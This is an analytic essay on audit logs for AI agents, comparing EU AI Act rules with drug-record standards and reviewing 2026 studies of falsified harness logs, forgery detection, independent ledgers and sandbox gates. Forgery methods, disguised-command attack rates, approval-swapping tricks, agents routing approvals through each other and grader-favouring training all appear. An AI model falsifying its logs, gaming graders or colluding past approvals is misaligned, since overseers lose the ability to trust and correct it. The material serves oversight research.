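Older rules still apply to agents that work in regulated fields. The security rule under HIPAA, the health privacy law, requires hospitals and insurers to have ways to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, whether a person or an agent causes it. CGMP would apply to an agent that fills in a batch record. Generally, no comparable rule covers an agent that books travel or manages a company's servers, so its operator decides what to log.

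### Cost, trade secrets and personal data

Companies can reasonably object that detailed logs are expensive. The EU's legislators accepted that the AI Act's high-risk rules as a whole were more burdensome than expected, but they gave no figure for logs.

Storing an agent's logs probably costs far less than having people read them. Suppose a company runs an agent 10,000 times a day and each run produces one megabyte of text. Six months of logs would take up about 1.8 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping them would cost about $36 a month. If a person needed five minutes to read the log of each run, the company would need more than 100 full-time reviewers. The cost of reading is a good argument against requiring people to review every log, but a weak one against keeping the logs.

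Developers may also worry about trade secrets, since a full log can contain the instructions, tool descriptions and methods that make an agent work well. The Act does not require firms to publish their logs, and authorities that receive them must keep them confidential. In AI Office cases, a company under investigation can see the office's file only on terms that protect other firms' business secrets. Logs could still leak from an authority, but drug makers have accepted a similar risk for decades when they show inspectors their formulas and production records.

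Personal data is the hardest of these problems. An agent that sorts someone's email may copy every message into its log, including messages from people who never agreed to use it. A hacker who steals the log gets all of those messages. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs can become targets and need their own protection. Under the Act, data protection law can override the six-month minimum for keeping logs.

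One reply is to log only the tool, time and result of each call, and leave out the text. Such a log would show that the agent sent an email at 10:42, but not whether it sent the right one. The FDA objected to a similar loss when laboratories kept a printed chromatogram and deleted the file.

A company could instead encrypt the full text, store it separately from the basic fields, and let investigators open it only after an incident or at an authority's request. This keeps the evidence and limits who can read it. It still leaves a large store of private messages, so it makes more sense for agents that handle payments or medical decisions than for agents that look up the weather.

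### Independent records, review and false logs

None of the AI Act's logging duties requires a second system to record events independently. The provider and the deployer may each hold a copy of the log, but both copies come from the same system, so any event the harness drops will be missing from both. The AI Office can appoint independent auditors, but they examine the records that the company already has.

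Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outgoing web requests, so the receiving site can verify that they came from the agent. If the site stores a signed request, it has a record that the agent's operator cannot edit, similar to the gate log at Ranbaxy. No rule requires the site to store it, and a site might reasonably object to keeping records for someone else's compliance.

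The Act also does not require anyone to read the log. Deployers must monitor the system and assign trained people to oversee it, and providers must monitor it after sale, but a firm could argue that dashboards and alerts meet these duties. Part 11 had the same gap until the FDA used an older CGMP rule to require review of audit trails. The AI Act's closest equivalent to the second signature on a batch record is its rule for remote biometric identification, which requires two qualified people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. That rule allows exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

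Falsifying a log is not a separate offence under the EU's AI Act. A system that cannot log fails the Act's requirements, and its provider must fix, disable, withdraw or recall it. A provider or deployer that does not keep its logs risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. An authority might argue that a firm with an edited log has failed to keep the one its system generated, but no court has tested this argument.

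The fine that comes closest to covering faked logs is lower. A firm that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* page. That applies only to information supplied in reply to a request, so a firm could fake its logs for years without incurring this fine if no authority asked to see them. An authority that did ask would still have to discover that the logs were false.

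## 2026: tests of whether an agent's log can be believed

An authority that receives an agent's log has to judge whether the log is genuine and complete. In 2026, several research groups tested how far this is possible. Most proposals for protecting logs rely on seals, which expose some kinds of tampering but not others.

### How a hash chain works

A hash function is a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same code. A hash chain applies this function to each entry's text together with the previous code:

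codeₙ = H(codeₙ₋₁, textₙ)

where H is the hash function. The log below is invented, and its codes have four characters, where real ones usually have 64.

| Entry | Text | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens the customer's file | 0000 | 8c1f |
| 2 | User refuses permission to email the file | 8c1f | 27be |
| 3 | Agent emails the file | 27be | f904 |

If someone later changes "refuses" to "gives" in entry 2, the new text will have a different code, say 51d0, but entry 3 will still contain 27be. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

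A person who controls the whole file can avoid this by recalculating every code after the change. The chain is then consistent again, but its last code is no longer f904. The usual defence is to send the latest code periodically to an outside party, such as a public timestamping service. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, acknowledges that without such a copy its chain would not reveal that a privileged user had rewritten the whole table.

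A chain can also fail to reveal that someone has cut entries from the end, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without entry 3. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test in which the chain identified the exact entry with a changed timestamp, a changed tool name or a forged signature. It did not reveal deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

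Seals add little delay. In the same work, all the checks on a request with one tool call, including the signatures, took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, while a model call usually takes seconds. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record.

In the *aiAuthZ* design, the codes in the chain cover a digest of each message instead of the message itself, so the operator can erase old messages, along with any personal data in them, and still prove that each decision took place. This partly answers the privacy objection to long-term logs.

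A chain proves integrity, meaning that nobody changed the entries after the software added them. It does not prove that the log is complete or accurate. If the harness never writes entry 3, the log has two entries with correct codes, and the latest code still matches the outside party's copy. If the harness falsely writes "gives permission" in the first place, it calculates a correct code from the false text.

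### Sealed logs with false entries

In September 2026, as part of their Hearsay study, Dai and colleagues modified aider, a harness for coding agents, so that it wrote false logs while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model had not written, which said that the agent had rerun the tests and that they had all passed. A hash chain over each log was valid in all 28 runs.

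The researchers then audited the source code of sixteen widely used agent frameworks, mostly for coding, including OpenHands, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the log. Fourteen either kept no durable log or rewrote or deleted it in normal use. The other two, aider and DeepSeek's harness, only added to theirs. DeepSeek's also calculated a checksum over its own log.

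An AI model read the code for this audit and had to cite a file and line for every finding. Three separate readings decided each question. A model from another company repeated the audit and also found no framework with a tamper-evident log that an outsider could check. Human annotators rechecked parts of the audit, but not this question. The code is public, so others can check the result, but the audit left out products with closed code, such as Claude Code.

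### Logs that nobody altered

A log can also be incomplete without intent to deceive. The SWE-agent run described earlier, in which the harness rejected a reply and kept no trace of it, was one of many with missing entries. When GPT-5.5 drove SWE-agent through 28 runs, the saved logs lacked 37 of its 412 tool calls (9%), with gaps in 19 of the runs.

In 21 of the 37 cases, the model had again sent several calls at once. In another 14, the call contained an input that SWE-agent rejects. The researchers could not explain the last two.

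SWE-agent refused those 35 calls, so they changed nothing in the files, but refused actions can still matter a great deal to an auditor. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent whose first email a policy check blocks. The agent rewrites the email, a person approves the new version, and the agent sends it. If the log contains only the approved email, an auditor can't tell a clean run from one in which the agent kept trying until something got through. Trial injections left the same kind of gap in drug laboratories' records.

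The number of logs with missing or mislabelled model output also depended on the model. With the same SWE-agent code, it was 4 of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 15 with GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 count is below 19 because the automatic check applies a minimum threshold to what it counts. A company that switches to a new model could therefore start losing entries without touching its logging code. But of the 365 unaltered logs in the main sets of runs, 33 had misleading gaps or labels, and 31 of those came from one harness, SWE-agent.

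A laboratory can often retest a tablet from a suspect batch, but running an agent again is a poor way to recover a missing log entry, because the second run may take different steps. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, ran 100 invented finance cases three times each on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. On average, 94% to 95% of the runs of a case ended in the most common decision, but only 45% to 52% made the same tool calls with the same inputs and results. The lowest possible figure with three runs is 33%, when all three differ.

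### Can a careful reader tell?

Dai and colleagues tested whether a reader can detect a false log. They ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, twice each, and gave the 140 logs to three AI models. They asked the models what had gone wrong in the code and whether the agent had fixed it. They also gave the models two files that the harness had not written: the output of the failing test and the final changes to the code.

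Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. None of them did so in more than 17% of runs when given only the finished code.

The models did much worse at judging their own evidence, and could name the right fault while still treating the agent's account of itself as proof. Each model had to cite passages from the log and state whether something other than the agent's own words supported them. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed such support for 87% of its citations, while a mechanical rule based on who wrote each passage found it for 69%. The gap was 46 points for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini. Human annotators agreed with the rule on 82 of 100 sampled citations.

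The researchers next made altered copies of 115 logs, leaving out, rewriting or adding one message in each copy. The three models and a panel of people judged altered and clean copies without knowing which was which. Three people judged each copy, and the majority decided the panel's verdict.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged by mistake | Omissions flagged | Rewrites flagged | Additions flagged |
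|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini caught the most only because it flagged almost everything. DeepSeek flagged logs with omissions about as often as clean logs, so its verdicts were almost no use for detecting omissions.

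Even the best of these readers would be of limited use where false logs are rare. If 100 of a company's 10,000 logs were false, Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about 49 of them and about 515 honest ones, at the rates in the table. Only about 9% of the flagged logs would be false, and about 51 false logs would go unflagged.

These rates depend on the forger's skill. The researchers revised their forgery script five times, until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick the altered copy when it saw both side by side. A newer model might catch more forgeries.

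Results from the 28 logs that aider had falsified as it ran suggest that a better reader might notice invented text more reliably than missing text. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether each log was a faithful account. It called all 14 logs with the invented paragraph unfaithful and named the paragraph every time, since the log contained no output from the tests that the paragraph mentioned. It doubted 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, hardly a higher rate than for the honest logs, where it doubted 5 of 13. When asked only what had happened in the run, the same model had quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's report in all 14 cases.

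### The second writer and the two-way check

Dai and colleagues then built a second log writer outside the harness's control. Any harness has to send requests to its model and act on a computer, so they put a recorder at each of these two points. One copies every message between the harness and the model. The other notes every program that starts, every file that changes and, in a later version, whether each program succeeded or failed. They seal the combined record, which they call the ledger, with a hash chain whose latest code goes to a public timestamping service.

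A script then reconciles the ledger with the harness's log in both directions. The "query" takes each message in the ledger and looks for it in the log, which finds omissions. The "reverse check" takes each message in the log and looks for it in the ledger, which finds additions and rewrites. In this invented run, the log has one error of each kind:

| Ledger | Harness's log | Result |
|---|---|---|
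| Model asks to run the tests | The same | Match |
| Harness returns "1 failed" | The same | Match |
| Model asks to delete a file | Nothing | The query reports an omission |
| Nothing | Model reports that all tests pass | The reverse check reports an addition |

The comparison needs a short rule for splitting each log format into messages, and a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately logs without sending to the model. A developer could misuse that list to excuse real findings, so it matters whether the researchers finalized the list before or after they saw the logs.

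The two checks found every omission and every invented paragraph in the 28 runs in which aider falsified its own log. The researchers then tried the checks on logs from other models, reading one log at a time as an auditor would.

| Logs | Altered logs reported | Clean logs flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions chosen beforehand |
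| Three harnesses, with GPT-5.5 as the agent and every rule fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading the clean logs. Most of the 37 flagged logs involved one harmless situation, a final tool result that the harness never sends to the model. The other two rows do not have this problem.

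The query reported gaps in 15 of the 84 clean logs in the second row, but these gaps were real, because SWE-agent had dropped the calls. In the third row it flagged 6 of 28 logs from the harness cline, which had shortened long file contents. To test whether the reverse check was too lenient to flag anything, the researchers compared 199 clean logs with the ledger of a different run, and the check flagged all of them.

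The researchers also gave the rules to an AI model and asked it to add 100 false passages that the checks would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, and all passed, because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. A stricter version, which limits such repeats, stopped all 50 attempts in the second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from cline.

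The ledger adds fairly little overhead. The recorder between harness and model added about one millisecond to each call, and the ledger was 2.78 times the size of the logs it checked. The researchers put the minimum at 1.08 times. Theirs was larger because some harnesses rewrite the whole file at every step and their system stored each rewrite.

Khatchadourian found the same pattern in a smaller test. He deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs by two small models. The records of repeated runs of each case still agreed perfectly, because they all lacked the same calls. A check for required tools caught half of the altered records. Comparing the records with the list kept by the component that executes the calls caught all of the altered ones and flagged none of the unchanged ones. But that component ran in the same process as the recorder, so a fault or falsification that affected both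 would have gone undetected. His result supports comparing the two records but, unlike the Hearsay study, he did not test their independence.

### What the second writer can miss

The position of the second writer matters as much as its independence. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues used a harness that changed failed tests into passes before either the model or the log received the result, so the ledger's record of messages to the model also contained the false result. Tests failed in 11 of the 14 runs with this harness. The recorder on the computer's side exposed all 11 because it had noted that the test program ended in failure, and it flagged none of 14 honest runs.

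In two of those runs the agent had not fixed the bug. Claude Sonnet 5 judged both correctly from the log alone, but reported the bug as fixed in both when it also had the ledger. Two runs are too few to generalise from, but a second record that repeats a lie can evidently make it more convincing.

The reverse check can't verify the last tool result of a run, because the harness never sends that result to the model. In the 84 runs, the checks missed only one rewrite, which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in that result. An auditor would probably care about that line more than any other. A record of whether the test program succeeded could expose this change, but not a change to the rest of the text.

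The system also assumes that the operator, who runs the computer and keeps the ledger, is honest. An operator who rewrote both records could make them agree. The only check on this was the model provider's own copy of the calls. The researchers retrieved copies of all 708 calls in the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. If one company both runs the agent and supplies its model, that company holds all the copies.

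No task in the study lasted more than seven minutes, and all of them involved programming in a closed environment. Companies now give agents work that takes hours, and longer runs may contain more text that the harness legitimately writes or shortens, which would make the comparison harder. An agent that books flights acts on someone else's computer, so a recorder on the operator's side would capture the request but not what the airline did with it. The researchers made the alterations themselves, usually one per log, so the study cannot show how often real operators falsify logs.

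In the study's favour, the group registered its predictions before each later experiment and listed the ones that failed. Forty-five of the 59 predictions held as written.

### When a claim about an agent can be checked

Auditors usually start from a claim, such as a company's statement that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) sets out what would make such a claim checkable. The company must name the policy, the period and actions the claim covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes each record. The parties must agree beforehand how the evidence will decide the verdict, and the auditor must be able to get the records. Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who writes them.

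The paper also contains a short proof that a company's own records can never establish that all of its agent's actions complied. The proof allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. It assumes that the company may omit actions from its records but never invents them, and that independent writers accurately record what passes through them.

1. An auditor has only the agent's log. It contains two emails, both with valid approval.
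2. In one possible history, these were the only emails, and the claim is true.
3. In another, the agent also sent a third email without approval, and the log leaves it out. The claim is false.
4. The log is identical in both histories, so any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A method that never gives a wrong verdict must therefore answer "undecidable".

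The same argument works for a log of any length, because the agent could always have sent one more email without recording it. Seals do not help, since the missing email changes neither the entries nor their codes. No model reading the log, however capable, can distinguish two histories that leave identical evidence.

A claim that an agent sent no email without approval is easier to disprove than to prove. To disprove it, an auditor needs one unapproved email, which can come from the company's own log, and a complete, independently written list of approvals to check it against. Proving it requires independent records in which any violation would have appeared.

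The conclusion depends on the company being able to leave an action out of its log without affecting anyone else's records. It can't do this where every email has to pass through a gateway that someone else controls, and the gateway's record can show whether the log omitted an email.

The standard of proof is also very strict. Auditors of company accounts normally offer reasonable assurance, not certainty, and a self-written log that includes failures and embarrassing entries is still some evidence that its writer is honest. The proof allows that kind of judgement, but it rules out treating the log as sufficient, however well the company has sealed it.

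Approvals raise a similar problem. If the agent's own interface records that the user clicked "approve", that record also comes from the party under audit. Zhao and colleagues therefore require an independent record of what the person approved, including the values that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient. One objection is that people who must approve every action will soon click without reading. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that a person could instead approve a defined batch of actions, which an auditor can still check.

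### One claim about email, five sets of evidence

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented company. Its policy requires a user to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The approval must name the recipient and contain the attachment's hash, so that nobody can swap the file afterwards. The company claims that every such email in March complied.

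The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server stores approvals, and a mail gateway records each outgoing email. Other teams run the server and the gateway.

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which require approval | Undecidable | Settings do not record what the agent sent |
| All three records agree on one email's recipient and attachment, and the server has the approval | This email complied | Separate writers recorded matching facts |
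| The agent's interface recorded a confirmation and the gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete list has no approval | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is false | A click in the interface is not the approval that the policy requires |
| The server's log is lost, and nothing else refers to an approval | Undecidable for this email | The approval may have existed |
| The agent's sealed log checks out and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four | Undecidable for the fourth email | Several people or programs may share the account |

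The verdict in the fourth row protects an honest company that has lost a file, but it could also benefit a dishonest company that gets rid of an incriminating one. Zhao and colleagues want the auditor to report the loss as a separate record-keeping failure, but they leave open who should bear the uncertainty. Under the American drug rules, the missing record would itself be a violation.

In the fifth row, the comparison reveals an email that the seal could not reveal, but it cannot show who sent it. The shared logins in drug laboratories pose the same problem.

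The paper uses the case only to illustrate its method, which it does not test on real disputes. It also defines independence loosely, counting a team elsewhere in the same company as an independent writer. But at Able Laboratories, one vice president ran both the testing laboratory and the department that checked it.

*HANSARD* (2026) places recorders outside the agent at five points, including tool calls, messages to other agents and task handoffs. Each recorder numbers its entries, so removing one later leaves a gap, as with the numbered forms that the FDA recommends. The design does not cover actions that bypass all five points.

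*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's requests, such as a mail service or a bank, sign a receipt for each one. In some competing schemes, the agent's operator holds the signing key and could choose not to issue a receipt. If the mail service had signed receipts, the company in the example could not have hidden the fourth email by leaving it out of its own log. To show that the agent sent the email, the receipt would also have to identify the agent and not just the shared account.

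## What drug-record rules would require of an AI agent's log

A hypothetical online shop lets an AI agent handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks whether the warehouse has received the returned goods, and tells an outside payment processor to send the money. The shop's harness writes the log. The EU's AI Act would probably not treat this agent as high-risk, so the shop could log as little as it liked. It would need a much fuller log to meet a drug laboratory's standard.

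### One refund under the ALCOA rules

This invented entry for one refund would meet the FDA's five qualities, as well as completeness from the longer ALCOA+ list.

| Field | Entry | Quality it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, harness 4.2, model version of November 3 | Attributable |
| Credential | A key that only the refund agent uses | Attributable |
| Authority | Refund policy 7, signed by the head of customer service, for payments under $100 | Attributable |
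| Request | 10:42:07, pay $38 for order 5518 | Contemporaneous |
| Reply | 10:42:09, the processor's full message, with its transaction number | Original |
| Grounds | The warehouse's receipt number for the returned goods | Accurate |
| Run | Number 212 of the day, first attempt at this order | Complete |

A laboratory analyst keeps the same name for years, but a company can replace the model behind its refund agent without renaming the agent. A log entry is therefore attributable only if it also identifies the model and harness versions. Even a version label may not be enough. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) used three models through their makers' online services and warned that such models can change without notice.

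The entry should also lead to a person. For a large refund, that is the employee who approved it. For a small one, it is whoever signed the policy that lets the agent pay without asking for approval. If the agent asked for approval and nobody answered, the log should record that too. In the permission system Jing built, an unanswered request expires as a refusal attributed to no individual.

An approval is useful evidence only if it covers the exact action that followed. Jing's first version checked the description of an action but not the file the agent was about to run, so an agent could get approval for one file and then swap in another. In a live test, two of seven such tricks deleted a decoy file. Once Jing tied each approval to the file's exact contents, none of the seven worked. A later version let an agent reuse an approval, until Jing made approvals expire on first use. Part 11's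 rule on linking each signature to its record has the same purpose.

The agent also needs its own credential with the processor, for the same reason that each analyst needs a separate login.

For the log to be contemporaneous, the harness should write one entry just before it sends a payment request and another when the reply arrives. If the computer crashes in between, the log will contain a request without a reply, and someone will know to ask the payment processor whether the money went out. If the harness saved its log only at the end of a run, a crash would lose the record of the whole run. The FDA expects chromatography software to save data after each injection for a similar reason. The time on each entry should come from a clock that the agent cannot reset.

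The original record of a payment is the processor's reply, word for word. If the processor answers "pending" and the agent tells the customer that the money has arrived, a log with only the agent's message contains a false result and no means of correcting it. Some harnesses shorten long replies before passing them to the model. The log then needs both versions, so that an investigator can see what happened and what information the agent had when it acted. The agent's written reasoning belongs in the log too, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can leave out what drove its decision. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

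Careful recording alone can't make an entry accurate, but the harness can take the outcome from the tool's reply instead of the model's description. It can also attach a reference to a record that someone else keeps, such as the processor's transaction number. Software can still mislabel what happened. In one version of Jing's system, a programming error made the part that approves actions crash on two kinds of request. The system treated each crash as a refusal, so the error made it appear strict.

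Legibility in paper records was about handwriting and correction fluid. In an agent log, it means that each field has a documented meaning, that software can still open the file years later, and that broken lines are visible. Jing found that when several programs wrote to the log at once, some lines came out garbled, and the software that read the log skipped them without warning. A separate check has to count those lines so that people know they exist. To correct a wrong entry, staff should add a new one that refers to it and leave the old one in place.

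### Failed, abandoned and repeated runs

An agent makes testing into compliance easier because the same request can produce a different answer each time and repeating it takes little effort. Suppose an insurer's agent should reject a certain claim but approves it in one run out of ten. An employee who wants the claim paid and runs the agent ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one approval. If the employee keeps only one approving run, that run's log can have all five ALCOA qualities.

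The drug rule would require the insurer to keep all ten runs. Each run needs a number from a counter that neither the agent nor the employee can reset, a link to earlier runs on the same claim, and a reason if someone stopped it early. A missing number needs an explanation, as it does with the numbered forms that the FDA suggests.

Developers may object that they run an agent thousands of times while building it and can't treat every attempt as a formal record. The FDA's advice to check instruments with samples from a batch other than the one being tested suggests which runs to keep. By analogy, the insurer could discard runs on made-up claims but would have to keep any run on a claim it has to decide, even one labelled a test.

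Logs can also lose records by accident. Jing's log was complete when programs wrote to it one at a time, but it lost 9.7% of the records when two wrote at once and 31.3% when eight did. Programs in a test like this probably write far more often than a shop's agents would, so the shop might lose less. But an ordinary check with one agent would not have found the fault. Jing fixed it by using a lock to let only one program write at a time and by confirming that each record had reached the disk. No records disappeared after that, though each write took about 4.5 times as long.

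### Matching the log with the processor's list

On one day, the refund agent's log lists 400 payments. The processor's list for the same day contains 403.

The shop's software compares the two lists in both directions by transaction number. All 400 logged payments appear in the processor's list, but three of the processor's payments are missing from the log. In two of these cases, the processor was slow to answer, so the harness sent the request again and logged only the attempt that got a reply. As a result, two customers received their money twice. The third payment used an old credential that both the agent and the shop's bookkeeping program hold, so the processor's list can't show which of them sent it.

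Comparing only the totals could miss mismatches. If the log had also contained three refunds that the processor never paid, both lists would have 403 entries. Some mismatches will be harmless, such as a refund sent just before midnight that the processor dates to the next day. Staff still need to write down the explanation, as a drug maker must when a batch yields more or less than expected.

Now suppose that four of the 400 logged refunds are false in a different way. The log contains a receipt for returned goods, but the customers never sent anything back. The amounts and transaction numbers match the processor's, so the first comparison does not detect the false refunds.

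A reviewer who reads 40 of the 400 entries at random has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of picking at least one of the four, and would have to read more than half the log for a 95% chance. If the software compares all 400 entries with the warehouse's own list of deliveries, it finds all four.

Reading the log can't reveal the three unlogged payments. The tests with a second writer showed the same limit for seals and careful readers. The shop cannot edit the processor's list, but it owns the warehouse, so the warehouse's list is good protection against a faulty agent but weaker against a manager who controls both it and the log.

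### Who may change the log

The FDA recommends that administrators of laboratory software be independent of the people whose results it holds. A shop that uses an AI agent has to protect its log from both its staff and the agent. An agent that can change files on a computer can often change a log on the same computer. It might do so by mistake, because of a malicious instruction in a customer's email, or because the entry would interfere with its goal.

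Jing's design deals with this through separation of duties, the old accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. It has four roles:

1. A planner, which is the agent, drafts an action.
2. A gate checks the draft against written rules and allows it, refuses it or asks a person.
3. An executor checks the approval again and carries out the action.
4. An auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

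The agent has no write access to the gate, its rules, the log or the auditor. In the shop, the agent would propose a refund, the gate would check the amount, and only the executor would hold the credential for the payment processor.

Jing ran the design on 313 test cases to measure its drawbacks. The cases ranged from routine file work to disguised forbidden commands. The table covers the disguised commands and the routine tasks. The sandbox is an operating-system barrier that limits which files a program can change.

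| Setup | Disguised attacks that got through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that check the text of each command | 43.6% | 0% |
| The four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| The four roles and the sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox made the largest difference at the end, but it also caused all the refusals, which affected six of 54 tasks (11.1%). In those six, the gate had approved the work but the sandbox allowed changes to fewer folders, so matching the two more closely might prevent many of the refusals. With so few tasks, the true refusal rate could be from about 5% to 22%.

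The low attack rate also needs some caution. Jing calculated the last row with a simulation of the sandbox, then actually ran 94 of the commands. Of the 66 that tested the sandbox, five (7.6%) took effect. That is close to the predicted rate, but the simulation had predicted that different commands would take effect. One of the five deleted a file on another drive that the sandbox should have protected. One researcher ran all of this on one Windows computer.

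Instructing the model to ask before doing anything dangerous was much less effective. Claude Opus 5 let 90% of the disguised attacks through, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 95% and GPT-6 Astra all of them. These figures come from a smaller sample, and Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request. A person answering those requests would have stopped some of the attacks.

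The separate log also slows the system as the log grows. Finding the oldest record among 50,000 lines took 676 milliseconds, which a better search method cut to 228. Jing expected a few hundred decisions a day to produce that many lines in a month or two. Neither delay matters much when a model takes seconds to reply.

Using a second agent as the approver may not keep requests and approvals separate. Jing quotes an industry warning that people can't approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other". The tests did not cover agents that cooperate to get around the gate.

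The design also does nothing to stop the company that owns the system. Jing assumes that the attacker is the agent, and whoever installed the gate can presumably rewrite its rules or the log. Separation inside a company can also fail, as it did at Able. If a shop put its finance department in charge of the log, that would protect the log from the team that runs the agent but not from the chief executive. Protecting it from the chief executive requires a copy outside the company, or an outside record such as the processor's.

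### Where the comparison with drug plants strains

The drug rules developed around people, pills and paper records, and some of what made them work has no counterpart in a company that runs agents.

The most obvious difference is volume, which is a bigger problem for review than for reconciliation. Nobody can read the logs of an agent that runs thousands of times a day, but software can match every payment with a processor's list, leaving staff to explain the mismatches. If a large company's agents made a million payments a day and one in a thousand failed to match for an innocent reason, staff would have 1,000 mismatches to explain daily. They would be tempted to exempt whole classes of mismatch, and one of those exemptions could hide a real fault.

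A drug laboratory's second reviewer is a different person with different habits, but if a company checks its agent with a copy of the same model, the copy may share the agent's mistakes. In Jing's tests, one model treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation and never refused anything, while the other two asked for confirmation even before some legitimate deletions. A reviewer from a different model family therefore seems a better check, although two models can still share a weakness.

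Because AI agents running the same model version are copies, a fault found in that version makes all its runs suspect. This gives investigators an advantage they lack in a laboratory, where catching one analyst cheating reveals little about the others. If the log recorded the model version, the company can find every suspect run, just as a drug maker uses lot numbers to find the products in a recall.

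Unlike the chemists at Able, an agent has no job to lose, so the threat of prosecution or a ban from the industry can't deter it. But training can push a model towards results that merely look good. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Apollo and OpenAI found that as this training progressed, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what the user had asked for. An agent could therefore have something like the analyst's reason to report a pass.

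An agent has no career to lose, so legal penalties for false agent logs would have to fall on the people who decide what to reward, what to log and whether to read the logs. The larger problem is that as agents replace staff, fewer people will see how the work is done and be able to report it. Insiders' tips exposed Able, Ranbaxy and Akorn.

A drug maker can retest its tablets, and the FDA can retest a study's reserve samples. An agent's decision leaves nothing to retest, and rerunning the agent is a poor substitute. When Jing gave three models the same case five times, using the settings meant to make their answers most repeatable, the answers agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

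The problem is smaller for actions than for decisions. If an agent sent money, a bank can confirm the payment. For a refusal or a recommendation, the log may be the only evidence, so there is a strong reason to keep the full input, the model version and the raw output. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, count understanding an incident after it happens as part of overseeing an agent. Keeping the model would also help, because investigators could at least run it many times and see how often it makes the same choice. A company that rents a model usually can't keep it, since the provider decides how long the version stays available.

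An agent's record also has less legal force than a drug record, because nothing like the adulteration rule applies to the shop. If its log lacks three payments, the shop corrects its books, and the other 400 refunds remain valid.

Lawmakers could write such a rule for agents, for example by presuming that an action without a complete record was unauthorised. This would give companies a strong reason to fix their logging, but it would also punish many that had done nothing wrong, because ordinary software bugs drop entries, as the tests of SWE-agent showed. Cancelling a payment or medical order could also harm a customer or patient who had relied on it in good faith. A narrower rule might suit agents that move large sums or give medical instructions. It would require the operator, rather than the injured person, to prove what happened whenever the log is incomplete.

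### Inspectors and embedded evaluators

The AI industry mostly lacks inspectors like the FDA's. The closest equivalent is a group of outside researchers whom Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting in late 2026.

Testing a finished model before release has the same weakness as testing a few tablets from a batch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons: a company may use a model internally long before the public sees it, many risks depend on the procedures and controls around the model, such as whether the company monitors every use, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo points to an attack that OpenAI's autonomous systems carried out on the AI company Hugging Face, and argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

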